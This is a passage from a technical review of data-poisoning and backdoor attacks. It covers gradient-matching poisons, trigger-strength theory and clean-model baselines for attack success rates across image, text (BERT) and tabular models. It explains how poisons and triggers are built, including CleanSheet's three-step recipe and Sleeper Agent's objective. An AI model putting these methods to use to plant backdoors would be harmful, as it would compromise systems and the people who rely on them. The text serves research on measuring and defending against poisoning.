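so the cats pull in a direction almost at right angles to the one the attacker wants. After the attacker has changed the pixels, the gradients are $(0.7, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.5)$. They add up to $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has length 1, and the cosine is

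$$\frac{3(0.8) + 4(0.6)}{5 \times 1} = 0.96.$$

The objective $\mathcal{B}$ has fallen from 0.90 to 0.04. Individually, the two poisons have cosines of 0.71 and 0.90, both lower than the cosine of their sum, because their errors partly cancel. An attack can therefore combine hundreds of poisons without any single image matching the dog closely.

The victim now takes one training step of size 0.1, which moves the parameters by $-0.1$ times the gradient. For a small step, the dog's loss under the label "cat" changes by about $-0.1 \times (3 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.6) = -0.48$. A step on the unaltered cats would have changed it by only $-0.03$.

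The victim also trains on clean data, including correctly labelled dogs whose gradients oppose the poison's. If the clean gradients add up to $(-1, 0)$, the total is $(-0.2, 0.6)$ and the dog's loss under "cat" falls by only 0.18. If they add up to $(-2, 0)$, the total is $(-1.2, 0.6)$ and the loss rises by 0.12, so the step makes the attack less likely to succeed. The cosine of the poison is 0.96 in both cases, because it measures whether the poison's gradient points in the right direction, not whether it outweighs the clean gradients.

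### Following the cosine through training

The attack has to work during the victim's training, at parameters the attacker never saw. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the victim's steps are small enough, and the cosine between $g_{\text{adv}}$ and the victim's whole training gradient is positive, each step lowers the dog's loss under "cat". If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive value, $g_{\text{adv}}$ shrinks to zero, so the loss levels off. Usually that means the model has learned to call the dog a cat, but a loss can also level off at a high value. The theorem assumes that the two gradients stay aligned during training, but the attacker has optimised their alignment at only one set of parameters.

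Geiping and colleagues measured whether the alignment lasts by training one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data. After each epoch, they averaged the cosine between $g_{\text{adv}}$ and the gradient of each batch, the small group of images used in one training step. The average was positive in both models early on. Later, it stayed positive in the poisoned model but was negative in the clean model, which means that ordinary training was making the wrong answer less likely.

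*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) applied gradient matching to backdoors and compared the cosine in three ResNet-18 models. The model trained on clean data had an ASR near zero, while those trained on a weaker and a stronger version of the poison had average ASRs of 33.95% and 85.27%. The stronger version had a much higher cosine throughout training. These values aren't comparable with those of Geiping and colleagues, because *Sleeper Agent* used the gradient of the poisons alone and Geiping and colleagues used whole batches of mostly clean images. In the two-parameter example, the poison-only cosine is 0.96 in both cases, while the whole-batch cosine is 0.57 when the attack gains ground and −0.18 when it loses ground.

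The cosine shows how the attack works and gives a graded measure even for a single target, but a low $\mathcal{B}$ on the attacker's model doesn't guarantee success on the victim's. In *Witches' Brew*, the attack succeeded every time when neither side cropped or mirrored images, 32.5% of the time when only the victim did, and 91.25% of the time when the attacker simulated the victim's changes. The match also weakens when the victim uses a different network design. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded against 45% of ResNet-18 models but only 8% of VGG11 models, an older design with 11 layers. Making the poisons on several designs at once, including VGG11, raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

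The cosine is also not yet evidence of target alignment, because both studies compared poisoned models with clean ones. To show that the alignment is specific to the target, an experimenter would have to compute the cosine for a second dog that the poison was not built for and find it much lower.

### The size of the gradient

In the two-parameter example, the attack fails when the clean gradients add up to $(-2, 0)$. If the poison gradients kept their direction but doubled in length, they would add up to $(1.6, 1.2)$. The total would then be $(-0.4, 1.2)$, and the dog's loss under the label "cat" would fall by 0.36. The cosine would be the same, because it ignores length.

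Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, argue that length is a particular problem for clean-label attacks. Since the model soon fits correctly labelled images, a poison can match the target's direction perfectly and still be too weak to outweigh the clean data. They added the squared Euclidean distance between the two gradients to the objective. Their best version multiplies it by the cosine term:

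$$D_{\text{mul}} = \|\bar g_p - g_{\text{adv}}\|_2^2 \times \big(1 - \cos(\bar g_p, g_{\text{adv}})\big),$$

where $\bar g_p$ is the average of the poison gradients. The example's poisons average $(0.4, 0.3)$, which gives a squared distance of 20.45 and a product of 0.82. Doubling their size leaves the cosine at 0.96 but lowers the distance to 16.4 and the product to 0.66. The new objective therefore rewards a change that the old one ignores.

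Earlier attacks aimed at one photograph, but a real object looks different from each angle, so Chen and colleagues tested the attack on several views of the same object. When they built poison with the cosine objective for one view of a car, it mostly failed on views from other angles. This is a sign of strong target alignment, but it makes the attack less useful. They then gave the attacker 10 photographs of a car from different angles and scored the attack on the other photographs of that car, about 90 of them. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The poisoning budget was 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

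| Data and model | No poison | Cosine only | Distance only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet64 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 0.7 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.1 | 82.4 | 87.3 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 0.6 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 81.9 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 48.4 | 16.5 | 56.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the product beat the cosine by an average of 19.5 points across four networks. More than half of that came from ConvNet64, which gained 46 points, while the other three gained between 8 and 15. The large gain on ConvNet64 fits a remark by Geiping and colleagues that matching by distance is the stronger attack on small, thin networks. Distance alone did much worse than the cosine on the ImageNet subset, so direction still matters. The product also did best in the older setting with a single target photograph, averaging 38.0% over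 three networks, compared with 29.7% for the cosine and 18.7% for distance.

An attack that works on unseen photographs of a car could also affect other cars. Clean accuracy on ResNet-18 fell by 0.16 points, about 16 of the 10,000 test images, so the poison didn't cause widespread errors on CIFAR-10's own cars. But the photographs of the targeted car come from a separate dataset of 20 cars, and CIFAR-10 accuracy doesn't show whether poison for one of them would also make the model misclassify the other 19.

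### Hidden triggers: Sleeper Agent

The backdoor by Souri and colleagues uses the same objective with a different $g_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker picks a patch $p$, a small coloured square, and a source class, say dogs. The gradient to imitate is the average, over many training dogs with the patch added, of the gradient under the label "cat":

$$g_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x \in \text{dogs}} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+p,\theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

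The attacker then alters correctly labelled cat images until their gradient points the same way. No training image contains the patch, so a person who inspects the data can't find it. The attacker adds it only at test time, to an image of a dog.

Plain gradient matching produced a weak backdoor. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and changes of up to 16 colour levels, it reached an ASR of 19.25% when the patch always sat in the same corner and 33.95% when its position varied. Souri and colleagues then made two changes. They poisoned the cats with the largest gradients, which favours size as well as direction, and they retrained the attacker's model on the poisoned data several times while building the poison, so that the match did not depend on a single clean $\theta$. Selection alone raised the ASR to 63.49%, retraining alone gave 59.42%, and both together gave 85.27%.

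The rate fell steeply as the pixel changes got smaller. The rates are averages over randomly chosen pairs of classes, with standard errors of 6 to 9 points.

| Largest change per colour value (of 255) | ASR |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37.32% |
| 10 | 55.75% |
| 12 | 63.31% |
| 14 | 78.03% |
| 16 | 85.27% |

The result mattered in 2021 because two earlier clean-label backdoors had an average attack success rate (ASR) of only about 4% under the same conditions, with networks trained from scratch. The new attack did not need a specially chosen patch, and its ASR was 82.05% when each run used a new random one. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images altered, the ASR was 44%, or 22% without retraining. The attack was much weaker when the attacker guessed the network wrongly. Poisons built on one ResNet-18 had an ASR of 29.1% on MobileNet-V2 and 32.0% on VGG11. Success also varied widely between class pairs,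 from nearly total to very little.

### Linear theories of the trigger

A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$ and decides by its sign. A trigger of strength $\alpha$ in direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) adds $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$ to the score. The attack therefore depends on the overlap $w \cdot v$, which measures how far training has turned the weights towards the trigger. Two papers calculate this overlap for the classic backdoor with flipped labels. Neither covers clean-label poisoning, in which the model may be able to classify the altered examples without learning the trigger.

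Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, study least-squares regression on random inputs that have no relation to their labels. With more examples than input dimensions, and in the limit of very large data and no regularisation (the penalty on large weights that many training methods use), their formula for the overlap becomes

$$w \cdot v = \frac{2\alpha\phi}{1+\alpha^2\phi}.$$

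If 1% of the examples carry the trigger, the overlap rises to 0.10 at $\alpha = 10$ and then falls to 0.08 at $\alpha = 20$. In this set-up the attacker uses the same strength in training and at test time, so the score shifts by $\alpha$ times the overlap. That shift still grows, from 1.0 to 1.6, so a stronger trigger remains better for the attacker.

That changes if something limits the trigger at test time, for example the size of a sticker on a road sign. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fix the test strength at $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ and vary only the training strength. Their inputs do carry information about the class: the two classes are clouds of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The ASR is then

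$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\, h_v - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $h_v$ is the average overlap of the weights with the trigger, $h_\mu$ is their overlap with the real difference between the classes, $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attack is a contest between the trigger and the evidence for the true class.

With squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the class difference, the overlap again has the form $A\alpha/(B + C\alpha^2)$, where the constants depend on the data. It peaks at $\alpha^\star = \sqrt{B/C}$. At $r$ times that strength, the overlap is $2r/(1+r^2)$ of its peak: 80% at twice the best strength and about 20% at ten times. Suppose $h_\mu/\sigma$ is 1.5 and $\alpha_{\text{test}}h_v/\sigma$ is 3 at the peak. The ASR is then $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93%. If $h_\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay the same, the ASR drops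 to 82% at twice the best training strength and to 18% at ten times. With no overlap it would be 7%, which is the model's ordinary error rate on that class.

A very strong trigger in the training data weakens the attack because the model can fit the poisoned examples with only a small weight in the trigger's direction, after which they add almost nothing to the gradient. At test time the trigger is weaker, so with that small weight it has little effect. Flynn and colleagues prove that the attack's effect peaks at some trigger strength for a wide family of convex losses, including the logistic loss. They also show that, for squared loss, the trigger works best in the direction in which the clean data vary least.

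The theory closely matched the results for logistic regression on real images from two CIFAR-10 classes. ResNet-18, which the theory doesn't cover, showed the same rise and fall in attack success rate as the training trigger grew stronger, over 25 runs with 5% of the data poisoned. Its clean accuracy rose with trigger strength, even over the range where the attack was improving.

A larger overlap doesn't always mean a higher ASR, because the ASR also depends on the spread $\sigma$ of the scores. Granziol and Flynn show that stronger regularisation reduces the overlap. But with about 1% of the data poisoned and dimensions like those of MNIST, stronger regularisation tended to raise the ASR, because it reduced the spread even more.

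## The unpoisoned baseline: how often the attack "succeeds" with no poison

In the two-cloud model of Flynn and colleagues, a trigger with no effect still has an ASR of 7%, because the model misclassifies that share of the inputs even without the trigger. Real models also make such mistakes, sometimes far more often. The unpoisoned baseline measures this error rate if the clean model has the same architecture and training recipe as the poisoned one and is tested on the same attacked inputs.

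For a backdoor, the experimenter tests both the clean and the poisoned model on inputs that carry the trigger. In the dog example, the only attacked input is the unmodified photograph, so each model gives one success or failure, and the experimenter has to train several. Suppose 3 of 20 clean models, each with a different random start, classify the dog as a cat, and 15 of 20 poisoned models do. The ASR is 75%, the baseline is 15%, and the poison accounts for the difference of 60 percentage points.

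### Style and syntax triggers in text

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, named this quantity the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

$$\text{ASRD} = \big|\,\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\,\big|.$$

Here $f_p$ is a model trained on partly poisoned data, $f_c$ is the same kind of model trained on clean data, and $T_p$ is a test set to which the attacker has applied the trigger. Both terms use the same $T_p$.

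Shen and colleagues proposed it after looking at text backdoors whose trigger is a property of the whole sentence. In the style attack, a program rewrites a sentence in the manner of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry or song lyrics. In the syntactic attack, a program paraphrases it into a fixed grammatical structure. The attacker rewrites some training sentences this way, labels them as the attacker's class, and later rewrites test inputs the same way. For comparison, Shen and colleagues included BadNet, an older attack that inserts a fixed word.

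The table gives their results for BERT, a language model they trained further on each dataset. SST-2 contains film reviews, HateSpeech and OLID contain hateful or offensive posts, and AG's News contains articles on four topics. All figures are percentages, except the ASRD, which is in percentage points.

| Trigger | Dataset | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style | SST-2 | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 |
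| Bible style | HateSpeech | 89.55 | 90.67 | 1.12 |
| Bible style | AG's News | 83.27 | 97.64 | 14.37 |
| Syntax | SST-2 | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Syntax | OLID | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
| Syntax | AG's News | 6.02 | 94.09 | 88.07 |
| Inserted word | SST-2 | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Inserted word | OLID | 8.24 | 100 | 91.76 |

The Bible style on SST-2 and the syntactic trigger on AG's News both reach an ASR of about 94%, but poisoning accounts for only 15 points of the first figure and 88 of the second. Across all four styles, three datasets and three language models, the clean models put 79% to 91% of the restyled sentences in the attacker's class, and poisoning added 0.2 to 17.8 points. On HateSpeech it added at most 4.6 points, and Shen and colleagues concluded that the style attack there does not count as a backdoor.

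Shen and colleagues offer two reasons for the high baselines. First, rewriting produces sentences unlike anything in the training data, and any model is unreliable on such sentences. A fluency test flagged 21.1% of the poetry-style SST-2 test set as sentences of this kind. Second, rewriting sometimes changes the meaning, so that the attacker's label becomes the right one. One restyled review reads "this is the great work of polanski", and the attacker's class was "positive". Since the clean ASR for the poetry style was about 80%, the unusual sentences can explain only a small part of it. The rest must come from changed meanings or from something that Shen and colleagues did not identify.

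A high baseline also limits how large the ASRD can be. On AG's News, the clean model left 16.73% of the Bible-style articles outside the attacker's class, so no backdoor could have scored an ASRD above 16.73 points. The poison added 14.37 points. If the poisoned model also misclassified everything that the clean one did, the poison moved 86% of the remaining articles into that class. The same calculation gives 74% on SST-2 and 11% on HateSpeech. The models therefore probably learned a working trigger on AG's News and SST-2, although the attacker hardly needed one.

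### The same triggers in a second benchmark

In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues built OpenBackdoor, a toolkit with 12 text attacks and 5 defences, and recommended reporting a clean model's attack success rate (ASR) with every attack. In their experiments on dataset-poisoning attacks, the ASR was around 20% with no poison. Low poison rates and correct labels weakened the attacks, so the baseline makes up a larger share of the measured ASR in those cases.

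They also trained BERT on a poisoned version of SST-2 after removing every poisoned example, which gives an unpoisoned baseline on slightly less data. The last column shows how close in meaning the attacked sentences are to the originals, with 100 as the closest.

| Trigger | ASR, 10% poison | ASR, poison removed | Difference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 100 | 12.28 | 87.72 | 92.97 |
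| Inserted sentence | 100 | 15.35 | 84.65 | 83.78 |
| Syntax | 86.08 | 32.46 | 53.62 | 66.49 |
| Bible style | 77.30 | 29.02 | 48.28 | 59.42 |

The two triggers that change the meaning most have baselines about twice as high as those of the other two. In an extreme example from Cui and colleagues, adding the trigger sentence "I love this movie" to a bad review could change the output of an unpoisoned model.

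Shen and colleagues measured a baseline of 80% with Bible-style sentences from SST-2 and a BERT model, while Cui and colleagues measured 29%. On AG's News the figures were 83% and 5%. The cause of the difference isn't clear from the published set-ups. Syntax is the stronger backdoor in both studies, but its lead over style on SST-2 is 58 points in one and 5 in the other. Researchers therefore can't reuse a baseline from another paper, even for the same trigger, dataset and model.

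Defences should be compared with the unpoisoned baseline too. CUBE, a defence proposed by Cui and colleagues, groups the training examples by their features, keeps the largest group in each class and deletes the others. It reduced the ASR of the style trigger from 77.30% to 22.43%. The model trained without any poison had an ASR of 29.02%, so there is no sign that any of the attack survived. Because the ASRD takes the absolute value of the difference, it would count this result, 6.59 points below the baseline, as 6.59 points of attack strength. A signed difference avoids the problem.

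### The baseline depends on the pair of classes

For images, the baseline depends heavily on which two classes the attacker picks. The rates mentioned earlier, 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats, are unpoisoned baselines from Dey and Islam's October 2026 audit of label-flipping backdoors. They used a ResNet-32, with a faint wave pattern over the whole picture as the trigger, and warn that success rates for different pairs aren't comparable without these baselines.

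Subtracting the baseline changes little for a strong attack but matters more once a defence has weakened it. With 1,500 wrong labels, 3% of the training set, the ASR was 99.7% for trucks and 94.7% for dogs, or 99.6 and 88.6 points above the baselines. Dey and Islam then deleted the training images whose labels fitted badly with the features from a separate network that had never seen those labels, and retrained. The ASR fell to 0.2% for trucks, close to the baseline, and to 24.3% for dogs. The dog figure is about a quarter of the original 94.7%, but about a fifth (18.2 of 88.6 points) after subtracting the baseline from both numbers.

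The defended rates for two further pairs were nearly the same as for dogs, at 24.4% for cats classified as dogs and 24.6% for cars classified as trucks. Dey and Islam treat the three results as equal, but the poison may have contributed a different amount to each. For example, if a clean model classified 6% of the cats as dogs and 2% of the cars as trucks, the poison would account for 18.4 points of the cat rate and 22.6 points of the car rate.

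### Faces that a clean model already confuses

An attacker who fools a face-recognition system can gain access as somebody else. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) reproduced a clean-label backdoor against models trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of news photographs. The backdoor was meant to make a model identify Colin Powell, the attacker, as George W. Bush, the victim, whenever a small patch covered part of Powell's photograph. The attack succeeded on every patched test photograph when the model was AlexNet, an early image network, trained to tell Bush from everybody else.

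They then ran photographs of Powell without the patch through clean and poisoned models, to see how much of the success was ordinary error.

| Model | Powell classified as Bush, clean model | Powell classified as Bush, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve people | 21.1% ± 3.4 | 25.4% ± 0.9 |
| Bush or not Bush | 30.6% ± 1.6 | 31.2% ± 3.0 |

The rates are similar with and without poison, and Zelenkova and colleagues attribute them to natural misclassification. Class imbalance may have contributed. Bush appears in 530 photographs and Powell in 236, and when a face is ambiguous, a network minimises its training error by favouring the more common person.

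These photographs had no patch, however, so the comparison isn't quite an unpoisoned baseline for the attack. A clean model mistakes between a fifth and a third of Powell's photographs for Bush, but the comparison doesn't measure how often it makes that mistake when the photographs are patched. A patch that hides part of the face could easily make the error more frequent, in which case the baseline for the ASR of 100% would be higher than 31%.

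### Triggers that need no poison

The patch on Powell's photograph has no natural connection with Bush. Some attackers instead optimise the trigger, which can then resemble the attacker's target class so strongly that a clean model also responds to it.

The two-cloud model shows how far this can go. There the ASR is $\Phi\big((\alpha_{\text{test}}h_v - h_\mu)/\sigma\big)$, where $h_v$ is the overlap of the weights with the trigger. For a trigger unrelated to the classes, only poisoning makes $h_v$ large. But an attacker can also point the trigger from the centre of the true class towards the centre of the attacker's class. Ordinary training already gives the weights a large overlap with that direction, namely $h_v = h_\mu/\|\mu\|$, so that a clean model has

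$$\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}} = \Phi\!\left(\Big(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}}{\|\mu\|} - 1\Big)\frac{h_\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $h_\mu/\sigma = 1.5$, as in the earlier example, the ASR is 7% with no trigger and 50% when the trigger's strength equals $\|\mu\|$. At twice that strength, the trigger moves an input from one centre to the other, and the ASR is 93%. The poisoned model in the earlier example reached the same 93% at its best trigger strength, but poison contributed more than 86 points of that ASR and none of the ASR here.

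In *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Network by Analyzing Training Data*, Ge, Wang and colleagues turned the idea into an attack called CleanSheet. They reasoned that poison works by making a model link some feature to the attacker's class, and that ordinary training photographs already do this for the features of their own class. For example, a model that recognises elephants responds strongly to tusks and trunks. An attacker who can extract such features has a trigger without poisoning anything.

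The attacker needs part of the victim's training data, which is realistic when the victim uses a public dataset. The attacker does not need the victim's model or any influence over its training. The attack has three steps.

1. Train several substitute models on the known data, with one model acting as a teacher whose outputs the others learn to imitate.
2. Search for a single pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $M$ that make all the substitutes output the attacker's class for many different inputs. The altered input is $(1-M)\odot x + M\odot\Delta$, so the mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces.
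3. Add the pattern to any input and submit it to the victim's model.

On models trained normally, with no poison in their data, the average baseline attack success rate (ASR) was 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 97.5% on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), and 70.3% on ImageNet. If a researcher had put the same pattern on 500 training images and reported an ASR of 98.7%, the backdoor would have looked excellent, even though the difference from a clean model could have been close to zero.

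Clean-label backdoors are at particular risk of appearing to succeed without any poison. Several of these attacks optimise the trigger on a substitute model so that the attacked model will learn it despite the correct labels, and this can produce a pattern that a clean model already associates with the target class.

Some papers in this area do report the clean-model rate, including *Sleeper Agent* (Souri and colleagues) and *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Checkerboard* uses a trigger that alternately brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels by 10 of 255 colour levels, in a pattern derived from a formula without any data or substitute model. With the trigger added to 20 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in the attacker's class, a ResNet-18 classified 95.72% of triggered test images from other classes as the attacker's class. A clean ResNet-18 did so for 5.20%. On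 three other datasets, the clean-model rate was below 0.1%.

Even the 5.20% baseline is higher than ordinary error would explain. The clean model misclassified 5.86% of normal test images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.65% of images would land in any one of them. The checkerboard seems to push clean models slightly towards this class, but the effect is tiny compared with that of the poison, which gave an ASR of 74.41% with a single poisoned image.

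Yang and colleagues compare their attack with nine others but report the clean-model rate only for their own trigger. On CIFAR-10 this makes little difference, because five of the nine had an ASR below 1% at this very small poison budget. On CelebA-8, a dataset of faces in eight classes, six of the nine had an ASR between 29% and 48%, and part of that could be baseline. The most uncertain figure is BAAT's 93.40% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. BAAT uses a generative model to edit the content of the picture instead of adding a faint pattern. This resembles a style trigger for images, and style triggers had some of the highest baselines in text.

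The baseline also has to be measured on the same model and at the same test-time trigger strength as the attack. For the syntactic trigger on SST-2, Shen and colleagues measured a baseline of 25% with BERT and 48% with an LSTM. Yang and colleagues raised the ASR on a small vision transformer from 35.77% to 79.63% by doubling the strength of the checkerboard at test time. Their baselines of about 5% on CIFAR-10 come from a ResNet-18 with the trigger at 1 and 1.5 times normal strength. Subtracting these from 79.63% would assume that an unpoisoned vision transformer reacts no more strongly to the doubled trigger than the ResNet-18 did to the weaker ones.

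### The wrong trigger

The unpoisoned baseline keeps the trigger but replaces the poisoned model with one trained without poison. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) also kept the poisoned model and changed the trigger, which they call a key. Besides the usual ASR, they measured the ASR on test inputs with a wrong key, a pattern the attacker had not used in the poison.

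Testing the poisoned model with a different trigger can reveal a failure that the unpoisoned baseline misses. Suppose 500 training images labelled "cat" have a yellow square in the corner, and no other training images have anything strange there. The model could learn that the yellow square means "cat", or that anything strange in the corner does. In both cases the ASR is low on a clean model and high on the poisoned one, so the baseline doesn't distinguish them. If a blue circle replaces the yellow square, the first model should classify a dog as a dog, and the second should still classify it as a cat. If the ASR were 95% with the right trigger, 60% with the wrong one and 5% on a clean model, then 55 of the 90 points gained from poisoning would not depend on the attacker's pattern.

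The result depends on the choice of wrong trigger. The wrong trigger should have about the same size and strength as the original, because a much fainter one would fail for that reason alone. It also has to be a pattern that the model has not in effect trained on. If the original is a checkerboard, the same checkerboard moved by one pixel would be a poor choice, because many victims shift images at random during training and the model would have trained on both versions. Random noise of the same strength would be better.

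### Side effects that survive the subtraction

When we compare a poisoned model with an unpoisoned baseline, we attribute every effect of the poison to the attack, including damage unrelated to the target or the trigger.

Dey and Islam's audit allows a rough estimate of how large that part could be. For dogs and cats, 1,499 of the 1,500 wrong labels were "cat", and 1,416 of the 1,500 were on dog images, which is 28% of all the training dogs. By the least-squares rule for label flips, relabelling a random 28% of the dogs as cats would change the prediction for any dog whose cat score was above about 43% of its dog score, with or without a trigger. Comparing the attack with the unpoisoned baseline can't separate this general drift from the backdoor's effect.

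The drop in clean accuracy limits how large the drift can be. Accuracy fell from 92.57% to 89.33%, or 324 more errors among the 10,000 test images. Even if all of these were dogs classified as cats, they would make up only 32% of the 1,000 test dogs. About 56 of the 88.6 points would still have to come from the trigger, unless gains on other classes offset further errors on dogs. Running the test dogs through the poisoned model without the trigger would measure the drift directly.

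An attack on a single photograph has no such limit, because one extra error barely changes clean accuracy. General damage to the model can then look like a successful attack. This happened when Zelenkova and colleagues tried to defend their face-recognition models by adding noise to the poisoned training photographs. More noise lowered the ASR up to a point, then raised it again. They attributed the rise to misclassification, because the noise had made the faces unrecognisable. If the baseline were an unpoisoned model, that rise would count as a stronger attack. To distinguish general damage from the attacker's intended effect, the comparison model also has to train on poison, with only the part that carries the attacker's aim changed.

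## True-label controls and controls on the altered input

Label flipping tries to steer the model toward the attacker's target through wrong labels, so a true-label control keeps every inserted example and corrects its label. The labels in clean-label poisoning are already correct and the attack works through pixel changes, so the experimenter has to scramble those changes instead.

### The same copy with the true label

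Alparslan used a true-label control in his experiment with copied table rows. He tested two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, which read the labelled rows, called the context, without training on them. He chose up to 50 target rows from each of 30 public two-class datasets, 1,480 in total. The context held at most 2,400 rows.

For each target row, he ran the wrong-label and true-label arms with one to five copies, which replaced the same randomly chosen context rows in both arms. He scored only the targets that each model classified correctly without an attack, 1,307 for TabICL and 1,316 for TabPFN. The table gives the ASR in the attack arm, averaged over the datasets.

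| Wrong-label copies | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 4 | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

The control arm covered the same targets at all five budgets, or 13,115 predictions, and only one target row flipped.

The averages combine very different results across datasets. For both models, one wrong-label copy flipped every target in a dataset of EEG recordings (electrical activity in the brain) and none in a dataset on pulsars. On the puma8NH dataset, two copies were enough to flip every target for TabPFN, while TabICL needed five copies to reach 98%.

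Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same contexts, including the copies. One wrong-label copy flipped 98.7% of the targets for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the last) and 1.8% for logistic regression. True-label copies flipped no targets for any of the three models.

The random forest's rate is close to what one would expect from its design. A standard forest trains each tree on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, so each row ends up in about 63% of the samples. If the trees grow until each leaf holds a single label, every tree trained on the copy gives the target the copy's label. A majority of the trees, about 63 in 100, therefore vote for the wrong class. Logistic regression can't bend its boundary around one row, so a single copy among 2,400 hardly moves it. It was also the least accurate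 of the five models without an attack, and Alparslan chose the datasets for the foundation models' performance, so the rates aren't a fair way to rank kinds of model by safety.

### What changed inside the two models

TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote. It spreads a total weight of 100% over the context rows, and each row's weight counts toward that row's label, so the weights show where a wrong prediction came from. Among the targets that flipped with one copy, the wrong label had 11% of the weight before the attack. Afterwards, the copy had 31% and the genuine rows of the wrong class had 45%.

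The copy was usually the heaviest single row, but its own weight doesn't explain the flip. If it had taken 31% of the weight and the other rows had split the rest in their old proportions, the wrong label would have had about 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.11, or 39%, short of a majority. The copy also made the model give more weight to genuine rows with the same label. With three copies, the copies alone held 72% of the weight and the true label kept only 4%. Three true-label copies reduced the wrong label's share from 7% to 1% over all scored targets.

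TabICL turns the target row into a vector, its embedding, and a small network predicts the class from that vector rather than by a vote. In targets that flipped, one wrong-label copy rotated the embedding by about 39 degrees on average, and five rotated it by about 59 degrees. The average embeddings of the two classes barely moved. Before the attack, about one of the target's 25 nearest genuine rows had the wrong label. After one wrong-label copy, about 21 did for targets that flipped and 7 for those that didn't. One true-label copy instead lowered the count from about one to 0.4.

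In both models, the same copy moved the target in opposite directions depending on how the copy was labeled. Alparslan measured these changes without intervening inside the models, so they describe how the models reached the wrong answer but don't prove what caused it.

### What the control isolates, and what it leaves open

Only the label differs between the arms, so the 53- or 65-point gap is the effect of the label given to a copy of the target.

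Results on the targets that the models got wrong without an attack support this. One true-label copy corrected 79% of them for TabICL and 84% for TabPFN, while the copies changed almost no right answers. With only two classes, copies that merely disturbed the prediction should have changed right answers as well as wrong ones. In addition, 17 targets had genuine duplicates with the true label in the context, and a single wrong-label copy flipped none of them in either model.

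A true-label copy adds evidence for the right answer, though, so it can hide a side effect of inserting the copy. Suppose a model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.30, and inserting a copy of the target raises this by 0.25, whatever the copy's label. Suppose the label then moves the probability by another 0.30, up if the label is wrong and down if it is true. In the attack arm, the probability ends at 0.85 and the prediction flips. In the control arm, it ends at 0.25 and the prediction doesn't flip, although the side effect alone would have raised the probability to 0.55, enough for a flip.

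The control also doesn't measure how much the attack depends on the copy resembling the target. A useful further control would leave out the copies and flip the label of one unrelated context row. If that also flipped the target's prediction, the model would be fragile to any wrong label, and the attacker wouldn't need a copy. Alparslan did not run this control. The model predicted each target's label eleven times, once without an attack, five times with wrong-label copies and five times with true-label copies.

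Alparslan's data nevertheless contain something close to this control. The model also used each poisoned context to predict the other test rows in the same part of the dataset, up to 599 of them. For those rows, the inserted copy is a mislabelled example built for a different target. Alparslan measured their AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. It changed by at most 0.001 on average, and by no more than about 0.010 on any dataset.

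This is good evidence that the attack is specific, but AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the poison shifted every row's score by the same amount, AUC would not change, even though rows near the threshold changed class. Counting how many of the other rows flipped would be a more direct test.

The label-flipping experiment in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026), which compared four kinds of attack on two network-traffic datasets, provides some of the missing evidence. The researchers relabelled malicious rows in a 2,000-row context as benign, without choosing the rows to resemble any target. With 5% label corruption (at least 50 wrong labels), accuracy on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset was 99.9% for an older version of TabPFN and 99.1% for TabICL. With 20%, it fell to 98.9% for TabPFN and 88.2% for TabICL. Unrelated wrong labels changed very few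 predictions until there were hundreds, or nearly that many, while one copy flipped more than half of Alparslan's targets. The comparison is loose because the traffic data are much easier to classify than most of his datasets.

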